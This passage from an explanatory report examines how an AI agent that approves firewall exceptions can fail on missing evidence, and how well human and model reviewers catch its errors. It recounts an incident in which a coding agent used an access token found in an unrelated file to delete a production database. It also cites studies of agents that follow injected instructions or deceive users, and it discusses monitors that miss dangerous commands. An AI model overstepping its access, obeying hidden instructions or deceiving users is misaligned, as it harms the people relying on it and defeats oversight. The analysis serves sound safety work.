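These losses need different remedies. A better search won't find a fact that nobody recorded, and raising the length limit helps only if the search has already found the fact. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cut the material for three sets of questions to 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The share of questions that the material could answer rose modestly between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and hardly at all after that. At 6,000 tokens, the material was still insufficient for 55 per cent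 of one set of multi-step questions.

### What models do with partial evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Joren and colleagues call this added context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. If it doesn't, the model should abstain or ask for more. The researchers tested five models from 2024 on 115 difficult questions, after people had judged whether the context for each was sufficient.

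| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient context | Wrong answers, insufficient context | Abstentions, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Only 52 of the questions had insufficient context, so the differences between models are rough. Still, Claude made the fewest errors of the five models when the context was complete, but answered wrongly more than a third of the time when it was incomplete. Testing an agent only on complete files can miss this problem.

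Models also abstained less often when given retrieved material. Claude declined to answer 84 per cent of questions without it and 52 per cent with it. Part of that drop is desirable, because the material answered many of the questions. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may also make a model more confident.

Their definition of sufficiency has an important limit for the firewall company, because it requires only a plausible answer, which may be false. "Test machine" is a plausible description of the server, so the context in the opening case was sufficient by that definition. Joren and colleagues built an automatic check that agreed with the human labels 93 per cent of the time, but a check of this kind would catch a missing inventory entry and pass an out-of-date one.

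A vague fact can do more harm than a missing one, because it can lead a model to answer when it should abstain. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, with "Not enough information to tell" as one of the options. Some passages named only the broad family of the disease in question, while others mentioned neither the disease nor its family. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 84 per cent of questions when the passage mentioned neither, but on only 55 per cent when it named the family. Two other models of similar size showed the same pattern. After adjusting for question difficulty, the average drop in abstention was 13.8 percentage points, and about half of the extra answers were wrong.

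To confirm the cause, Rayeed and colleagues took 130 passages that named the exact disease and edited each in two ways. Models abstained 17.4 points less often when the name was replaced with that of the disease family than when the sentence containing it was deleted. Neither a larger model nor an instruction to abstain on broad categories solved the problem. The firewall equivalent might be an inventory entry that reads "finance department database". The entry doesn't show whether the server holds payment records, but it has enough detail for the agent to guess, so a blank entry might be safer.

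*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot from the same month, is more encouraging. It tested models on three-part questions about subjects such as visas and university admission, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 per cent of the parts that the material did not cover. The rate fell to zero after one added sentence told the model to answer only from the material and point out any gaps. For the older Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 90 to 6 per cent. When a stricter model judged the same answers, Haiku's rate was 85 per cent without the added sentence and 2 per cent with it. One person wrote all 30 cases, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

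These results conflict less than they seem to. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Setiawan tested small models under several conditions, including one that replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to Mohammadi's summary, an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Like Setiawan's altered passage, an out-of-date inventory entry gives the agent a plausible wrong answer. The firewall company should add the instruction, which takes almost no effort, but expect it to help more with blank entries than with vague or outdated ones.

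Newer benchmarks show that models still guess when they lack evidence, and that they can also abstain too readily. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4 was good at refraining from such answers, but it also abstained too readily, at an average rate of 26 per cent against 6.5 per cent for GPT-5. Rayeed and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a broader 2025 benchmark, as further evidence that models often guess when they should abstain.

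### Facts that arrive in pieces or through other agents

An agent can also perform badly when it receives every fact, but in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into fragments and revealed them over several turns of a simulated conversation. Across six kinds of task, 15 models performed 39 per cent worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. A model that made a mistake early usually did not recover.

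ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named this one of its outstanding papers. The models mainly became less consistent. According to finisky's blog summary, *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, their aptitude (how well they did at their best) fell by about 15 per cent, while their unreliability (the gap between good and bad runs) rose by 112 per cent.

The models included GPT-4.1 and o3, so the loss may differ in current systems. Follow-up work has looked for training methods that reduce it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) tests one on five small models. It uses the models' accuracy when all the fragments arrive in a single message as the upper limit, since that message contains the same information as the conversation. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) trains models with a memory on school mathematics problems split into fragments, and reports that the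 benefit carries over to other tasks.

Firewall tickets often change over several comments. The requester might name the server in one comment, change the port in the next and shorten the dates a day later. The company can give the agent such tickets twice, once as a conversation and once with all the current facts in a single message. If the recommendations differ more between the two versions than between repeat runs of the same version, the format is affecting the decision. Software could then compile the current facts into one message and start a fresh session for each decision.

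More can go wrong when several agents share the work. In a hypothetical scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, planning, retrieval and execution agents hand tasks to one another. A small coordination flaw makes them replan and pass on unclear subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, agents invent output, and later agents accept it as true. Up to this point, no attacker is needed. One of the agents then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system.

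Suppose the firewall company has one agent look up servers, a second summarise the results and a third recommend a decision. The lookup times out, and the first agent reports "no payment data found", which is literally true because the search never ran. The third agent cannot detect the failure unless the timeout warning is included in each handover. If a warning has a 90 per cent chance of being included in each of three handovers, it reaches the end 73 per cent of the time.

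Even an agent that adds no new facts can lose such a warning. In Mohammadi's pilot, the main error that remained after the added instruction was overstatement. For example, the material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model answered with a flat "no". If the next agent sees only that answer, it can't tell that the material said "many". The stricter judge found unsupported additions of this kind in 17 per cent of Haiku's answers on the parts the material covered.

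MAST, a 2025 classification of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues, has separate entries for withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. There is still little evidence on how to prevent such failures. Xu and colleagues mapped the research on agent security and found that defences for single models are well established, but work on interactions between agents remains largely exploratory.

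### Why a gap is harder to notice than a conflict

An agent that receives two conflicting records can compare them, but it will detect a missing record only if it expected to receive it. The engineer reading the agent's summary has the same difficulty, because the summary can be just as fluent without the missing fact.

Tests don't show that models always find gaps harder to spot than contradictions, though. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) used questions whose answers depend on a chain of linked facts. In one set-up, a model recognised 98.5 per cent of cases where a necessary fact was missing, but reported only 78.4 per cent of the more distant contradictions. Seven other models, all open, were less careful about gaps, answering between 17 and 51 per cent of the unanswerable cases in one dataset and between 2 and 26 per cent in another, depending on the model. *LIT-RAGBench* also found that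 many models missed contradictions because they relied on a single source.

The form of the question may explain why gaps were sometimes easy to find. If someone asks where a film's director was born, the question shows that the answer requires the director's name and birthplace. "Should this contractor have access?" doesn't show which ten facts are needed to answer it. With a written list of required facts, both the agent and the engineer could see which ones were missing.

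### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and vehicle-tracking software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that it happened on a Friday afternoon, which was 24 April, and the AI Incident Database gives the same date. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News article by Leib (2026), implies that it happened on the Saturday, but Crane's account is the more direct source.

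The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single delete command. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on.

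| What the agent had | What it assumed | What it could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| The volume's ID | The ID belonged only to staging | Which environments used the volume |
| A working access token | A deletion would affect only staging | Railway's documentation |
| A credential mismatch | Deleting the volume would fix it | Whether Crane wanted anything deleted |

Both checks on Railway's side were available. Ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* showed how to get the details of a volume in a specific environment and warned that deletion was permanent. The warning might have made the agent more careful, but the agent would have needed the lookup to identify what it was about to delete.

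This reconstruction relies partly on the agent's own explanation, which Crane requested afterwards. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. A model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it is accurate, so the explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command. The deletion itself is not in doubt, because Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same command.

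In its explanation, the agent also quotes a rule against guessing. Crane writes that the rules it cited match Cursor's documented instructions and his company's own. If so, the agent already had an instruction much like the one that worked in Mohammadi's pilot. Such an instruction can help only when the agent recognises that it is guessing. A token with narrower permissions would have blocked the command, but the agent would still have been wrong about the volume.

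Crane also lacked information. He wrote that the latest recoverable backup was three months old, and he spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept backups at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Crane's conclusion on Saturday was reasonable given what he could see. On Sunday he reported that Railway had restored the data, as Leib notes.

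Fortune (2026) describes a similar incident. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. A small setup mistake on the laptop meant the automation could not distinguish the real system from what was safe to delete. It was supposed to clean up only duplicates, but it erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from his hosting provider. In both incidents, the missing fact was which system the command would affect. The matching check for the firewall agent is to confirm the server's identity on the live network before relying on its inventory entry.

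### List the evidence and block incomplete decisions

The company should first list the facts each type of decision requires, where each fact comes from and how old it can be when the agent uses it. The ages below are illustrative.

| Required fact | Source | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Login system | 1 day |
| Whether the project owner agrees | The owner, through the company directory | 7 days |
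| Which server the request concerns | Live network | 1 hour |
| What data the server holds | Scan of the server's contents | 1 day |
| Who owns the server | Inventory | 30 days |
| Which address the contractor will use | Contractor register | 7 days |
| Which port the work needs | Request form | This request |
| When access should end | Request form | This request |
| Which policy applies | Policy register | 1 day |
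| Whether the security scan found problems | Completed scan report | 7 days |

A team that lists from memory what its engineers consult will probably leave out things they check without thinking. It can instead watch an engineer decide 20 requests without the agent and note everything she consults, including the colleague she calls to ask whether a server is still in use. If the agent can't ask that colleague, it won't have the answer, because no system collects it.

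The age limits should depend on how quickly each fact changes. If 2 per cent of servers change their contents each month, an inventory entry that was right when someone wrote it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong after a week, 2 per cent after a month and about 11 per cent after six months (1 − 0.98⁶). The record needs the date when somebody last verified the fact, because the agent may have fetched a six-month-old entry only a minute ago.

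Each row also needs a status that separates "checked and found nothing" from "could not check". The status and date should be fixed fields that software copies unchanged, because an agent that rewrites them in prose may drop them. A timeout would then reach the last agent as a failed lookup, whatever the agents in between wrote about it.

Software outside the model should block any approval while a required fact is missing or too old. It can try to fetch the fact again and pass the request to a person if that fails. If a person handled all 366 incomplete requests at $20 each, the cost would be $7,320 a month. If each false approval costs $5,000, the block would pay for itself by preventing two a month.

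This kind of block checks that a fact is present and recent, but not that it is true or precise. If the form accepts any text, busy requesters will soon type "n/a" or "finance database". The company can reduce this by accepting values only from the listed source and, where possible, from a fixed set of options, such as "payment data", "other personal data" and "neither". A deliberately false entry in the source would still pass.

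### Test by removing one fact at a time

The removal test shows whether the agent notices a missing fact without help. The team takes 50 requests that the agent rightly approves when it has all ten facts. For each request, the team removes one fact, runs the agent, restores the fact and repeats this for the other nine. This takes 500 runs, plus 50 with nothing removed. A request is sound only if all ten facts check out, so the agent should fetch the missing fact or escalate in each of the 500 runs.

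Suppose the agent escalates in 445 of the 500 runs (89 per cent) and approves in the rest. An average that looks tolerable can include very uneven results for different facts. The agent might escalate in 48 of 50 runs when any one of nine facts is missing, but in only 13 of 50 when it isn't told what data the server holds. The team has then found that the agent will approve access to a server without knowing what is on it. The agent may also give that fact little weight when it is present, which the team can test by changing its value.

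Even if the agent never approves in 50 runs that omit a particular fact, its true approval rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The 50 complete requests show whether the agent simply escalates everything.

Before the team counts a run, it should search the whole input for other traces of the deleted fact. An agent that approves or refuses a request based on such a trace has not failed to notice that information is missing. In *Less but Sufficient*, deleting one fact made the answer impossible to work out in only 41 per cent of cases in one dataset and 44 per cent in the other. At the firewall company, the name "payments-db-2" would reveal what the server holds even with the data field empty, and an old comment on the ticket might do the same.

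Removing facts one at a time covers most of the gaps the company should expect. If each fact goes missing 2 per cent of the time independently, about 333 of the 366 incomplete requests lack exactly one fact, and about 32 lack two or more. Outages are the main exception because they remove several facts at once, so the team should also disconnect each source in turn.

Rayeed and colleagues' results suggest that deletion may be the easiest kind of loss for a model to notice. The team should repeat the test with a vague version of the fact, with a version that was true six months ago and with an error message in its place. For the old version, it should compare runs with and without a date the agent can see. If the agent escalates no more often when the date is visible, adding dates to its input will not protect the company, and the software block has to enforce the age limits.

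The team should run the tests with the block switched off, to measure the agent, and again with it switched on, to measure the whole system. Neither version can reveal a fact missing from the list, because the tests only remove facts that are on it. The team will find such facts mainly through mistakes, so whenever a bad exception goes live, it should work out which fact would have changed the decision, add it to the list and run the removal test on it.

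## Measure whether reviewers catch the agent's errors

The tests so far measure only the agent. Its remaining false approvals go to an engineer for sign-off, so the company also needs to measure how many she catches. Listing "an engineer approves every exception" as a control in the threat model, without a miss rate, amounts to assuming that she catches every false approval.

In the company's illustrative figures, the agent recommends 1,920 approvals a month, 20 of them false, and reviewing them all costs $38,400. Whether that money is well spent depends on the share of false approvals the engineers catch.

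| Share caught | False approvals that go live | Loss prevented | Result after the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | $60,000 | $21,600 gain |
| 20% | 16 | $20,000 | $18,400 loss |

The company could hardly use its approval log to tell these two cases apart. If the engineers never refuse a sound request, they will sign 99.4 per cent of recommendations when they catch 60 per cent of the false approvals, and 99.8 per cent when they catch 20 per cent.

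Reviewers also refuse sound requests. If the engineers refuse 5 per cent of the 1,900 sound requests and each refusal costs $100 in delay, the company loses another $9,500 a month. The company needs to measure both the share of bad requests that reviewers catch and the share of sound ones they refuse, because someone who refuses a fifth of all requests at random will catch a fifth of the bad ones without any judgement.

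### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The firewall engineer makes this error when she signs a false approval with the evidence against it on her screen. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. She makes this error when she never looks into a request because the agent didn't escalate it.

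*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. The clearest experiment it reports is by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not prevent it. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

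NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a more recent trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received advice without errors, and others received advice in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course did not fully protect them from the effects of wrong advice.

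Three conditions at the firewall company could make the bias worse. The first is time pressure, since an engineer who spent 160 hours a month only on these reviews would have five minutes for each. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, reports that how closely software practitioners watched agents depended on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, and practical factors such as time and fatigue. The second is the agent's good record, because the engineer sees 95 sound approvals for every false one. The third is the difficulty of checking the agent's work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify independently.

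There is less evidence on fluent explanations. The same review finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent, assured language plausibly makes the bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

Not every study finds that people defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians were not just adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment, which is what the firewall company needs to know about its engineers.

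### How people handle agents' requests for permission

The largest body of data on people approving agents' actions comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97 per cent.

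Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That figure alone can't establish this, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Other figures in the same article are stronger evidence. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. About 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

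Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 testers, whom it hired through a research company for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, in which a separate model judges each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

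Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less at stake than an engineer protecting payment data. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, and the commands were blatant. A false approval based on an old inventory entry would be much harder to spot.

People did better in a smaller study with less repetition. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 out-of-scope actions, or 40 per cent. They were somewhat selective, since 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only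 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may reflect what the person wanted, so 40 per cent may overstate the error rate.

Yan's other two groups suggest that fewer prompts are not enough to make people careful. In one, a model handled 8 of the harmless actions and people decided on the other 10. They approved 46 per cent of the out-of-scope actions. In the other, people first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the out-of-scope actions that these rules sent back to them. The 67 per cent is not strictly comparable with the other groups' figures, because people saw an action only if they had asked to, but they were clearly not strict even after writing the rules. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so the firewall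 company would learn little from asking its engineers whether they feel in control.

### Relying on the summary or repeating the check

An engineer can catch only the errors that her evidence reveals. If she approves based on the agent's summary alone, she is relying on the agent under COSO's test. She may notice that the summary contradicts itself, but not that the inventory is out of date.

Repeating the check may not reveal this either. If the engineer looks the server up in the same inventory, she will find the same wrong entry and sign with more confidence. She needs an independent check, one that uses evidence or methods other than the agent's output, such as a scan of what the server holds today.

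Under COSO's test, a company that repeats the work on only a sample also avoids relying on the agent, but it gets little protection. Suppose the engineers fully recheck a random 10 per cent of the recommended approvals, or 192 a month. On average the sample will contain 2 of the 20 false approvals, and the other 18 will go live unless something else stops them. There is about a 12 per cent chance that the sample contains none. COSO's definition concerns evidence about controls over financial reporting, where a sample can show whether a control generally works. At the firewall company, one bad exception can expose the payment data, so a sample is better for measuring the error rate than for preventing losses.

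*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the evidence on the reviewer's screen matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look fine. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to the step that created it and to the user's original restriction.

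Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of screen, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The command, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
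| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding evidence. Stating the consequence may have helped further, with a reduction of 7.9 points compared with the full log after statistical adjustment, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The researchers call the results exploratory and did not register their analysis plan in advance.

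*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that long lists of an agent's steps overwhelmed people, while summaries of those steps could hide errors. A new interface raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong. The firewall company should therefore judge a new approval screen by how many errors engineers catch with it, not by whether they say they prefer it.

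In the opening case, the screen could show that the rule would let a contractor's laptop reach a server that, at nine o'clock this morning, held payment records. The company's software should generate that statement from the live scan and the exact rule, because an explanation from the agent would repeat the inventory's mistake.

### A second model as reviewer

Engineers are expensive and miss errors, so the company might add another model to review what they sign. Suppose the engineers catch 12 of the 20 false approvals and miss 8. If the second reviewer catches 60 per cent of those 8, 3.2 remain. If it tends to miss the same errors as the engineers and catches only 20 per cent, 6.4 remain.

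Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal this difference. The second reviewer might catch 12 of the 20 false approvals, but 10 or 11 of those could be ones the engineers had already caught. Each would catch 60 per cent alone, but together they would catch about 68 per cent, instead of the 84 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The company has to measure how many of the errors missed by the first reviewer are caught by the second.

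Anthropic's experiment shows this kind of overlap between people and a model. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People had refused only 6 of those (5 per cent), so adding their decisions to the check would have cut its misses only to 110. Of the 937 commands that the check blocked, people had refused 137 (15 per cent). If people's misses had been independent of the check's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps some of the commands looked less dangerous than others.

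Models from different companies can also make the same errors, as Kaddour and colleagues' three models did when most of their shared predictions about software repairs were wrong. COSO suggests comparing outputs with a deterministic algorithm as well as cross-checking between independent models. The algorithm looks safer wherever a rule can settle the question.

A model may also be too lenient towards its own work. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, models overrated repairs by other copies of themselves, but each model reviewed only repairs by its own copies, so it might equally have overrated any plausible repair. In Li, Fung and colleagues' study, by contrast, models condemned most of their own violations when they judged them afterwards. To separate the two explanations, the firewall company could have two models each write half of a set of recommendations, then have both review the full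 set and check whether each model passes more errors in its own half than in the other model's.

Disagreement between models can still help a person. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial gave both cues together, so it can't show how much the three models contributed or whether one model would have worked as well.

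The second model's inputs also matter. Anthropic gives its check the user's messages and the agent's commands. It withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the check to approve something, and the results from the agent's tools, which can contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the check did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The firewall company could likewise give its second model the request, the policy and the live scan, but not the agent's justification. The second model would still receive the requester's explanation, so a false claim of an outage could mislead both models.

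Even with these precautions, the check missed 17 per cent of the 52 real cases, and with so few cases the true rate could be between about 10 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. The check's stricter first stage alone missed fewer cases but wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4 per cent for the full check. At these rates, the firewall company's 1,900 sound requests a month would produce about 162 false alarms with the first stage alone and about 8 with the full check.

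A cheap second reviewer can be worth having even if it misses most errors. At an illustrative 50 cents a review, checking the 1,908 approvals that the engineers sign would cost $954 a month. Catching 20 per cent of the errors they missed would prevent $8,000 of losses a month, before the cost of false alarms. But 6.4 false approvals would still go live each month, and the company should not let the engineers review less carefully because a second check exists.

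### Insert known errors

The company can measure whether its reviewers catch errors by slipping requests with known errors into their normal queue. COSO lists simulated attacks and reviews of how well people operate controls among the periodic evaluations that can find what routine monitoring misses.

The security team builds test cases from requests that the agent has wrongly approved. It changes the names and dates, has the agent produce its usual summary and confidence figure, and mixes the cases with ordinary requests. The deployment script has a list of the test cases and does not write their firewall rules, even if an engineer approves them, so a missed error never opens the firewall. The engineers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when or on which requests.

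If the engineers catch the errors in all 30 cases, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that their miss rate is below about 10 per cent, because reviewers who miss one error in ten would still catch 30 in a row about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 cases without a miss, and showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299.

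A smaller test can still show whether review is worth its cost. The engineers need to catch about 38 per cent of false approvals for review to cover its $38,400 cost. If they catch 18 of 30 false approvals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate is about 41 to 77 per cent, so review is probably worth its cost. If they catch 12, the interval is about 23 to 59 per cent, and the company needs to test more cases. Thirty cases split among four engineers are far too few to rank them individually.

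The team also has to keep errors rare in the test, because people may look harder when they keep finding mistakes. Published studies differ greatly in how many errors they included.

| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests each person saw | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| Yan (approval of every action) | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |
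| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a whole session | 14% |

The study with the rarest errors has by far the lowest catch rate. The tasks, the people and the definition of a bad request also differ between studies, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. Still, only about 1 in 96 recommended approvals at the firewall company is false, so the last row is the closest match. Adding 30 test cases in one month would raise the share of false approvals from 1.0 to 2.6 per cent, while adding 10 a month for three months would raise it only to about 1.6 per cent.

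The test cases should cover different kinds of error, such as an out-of-date inventory entry, a false claim of an emergency and an end date that is too late. An engineer who notices every wrong date may never question the inventory, and that would not show in an average across all the errors. At least a few cases should involve an agent that is actively misleading its user, because people seem especially bad at noticing this. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6 per cent of the 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them.

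The team should record when each engineer saw each case and how many requests she had already handled that day. If her catch rate falls after the first 50 requests, as it did among Anthropic's testers, shorter shifts may help more than further training. The team can also show some engineers the agent's summary and others the live evidence, then compare how often each group catches errors and how often it refuses sound requests. The team should repeat the test regularly, because reviewers can also become less careful over months.

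### The dispute over human approval

Some security specialists think human approval of individual actions has already failed. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, who manages threats in the aerospace and defence industry, calls relying on it a "dangerous fallacy" for agents that work at machine speed. He argues that reviewers who can't follow thousands of data points a second end up approving actions without scrutiny, and that people should audit the rules agents work under instead of individual transactions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's 93 per cent approval figure.

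Tidwell offers no data, and the approval figure can't support the argument, for the reason given earlier. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence for this side: the automatic check blocked 800 dangerous commands that people had approved. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. However, a model graded the harm, and because users chose which mode to work in, the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work.

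COSO and Anthropic both support keeping a person in the decision. COSO asks for human corroboration in proportion to the risk. Anthropic warns in its first article that the automatic check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in the later one, despite the experiment, it still recommends that people review such changes themselves. Yan's study provides some experimental support, since people who decided on every action blocked about 20 percentage points more out-of-scope actions than people who set standing rules. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the approval screen accounts for part of the failure, because unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the worst screen and the best.

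Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps but still oversee the agent. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of another Anthropic study, reports that the use of automatic approval in Claude Code rises from about 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. An interruption can stop a long coding task before it does harm, but it comes too late for a firewall rule that takes effect within seconds.

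The two sides are partly considering different tasks. The case against human approval is strongest when reviewers face long runs of small, similar requests, and the case for it is strongest when they make a few consequential decisions with good evidence on the screen. Claude Code's users behave differently in these two situations, approving almost every command but rejecting more than a third of plans. The firewall company's engineers face a long queue of consequential decisions, so neither side's evidence is enough to predict what they will do.

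The company can also keep a named person responsible for the agent without asking her to sign 1,920 approvals a month. If the engineers catch fewer than 38 per cent of the inserted errors, their approvals cost more than the losses they prevent. The company should change what the engineers see or how many requests they get, and test them again before it counts their approval as a control.

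## Detect bad recommendations that have become routine

When an engineer signs a false approval for an exception, the company's dashboard counts it as a correct answer. The ticket also enters the archive, where the agent will find it when a similar request arrives. After enough repetitions, the agent and the engineers may treat the wrong recommendation as standard practice.

### Normalisation of deviance

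The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was erosion of its O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. Engineers had seen such erosion on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find managers who had broken the rules under pressure, but the records showed that NASA had a clear decision process and followed it consistently. Engineers looked for the fault after each flight and fixed it, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance", a term made widely known by her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

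*System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan that compares Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, explains why the warnings caused so little alarm. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by flights with less damage or none, and engineers believed they had solved the problem. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others were so frequent that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

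Every NASA launch went through a formal, adversarial review, but this did not break the pattern because the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information and analysis. The internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and the external safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the organisation's workings hid how serious the damage was, even though everyone at NASA knew about it.

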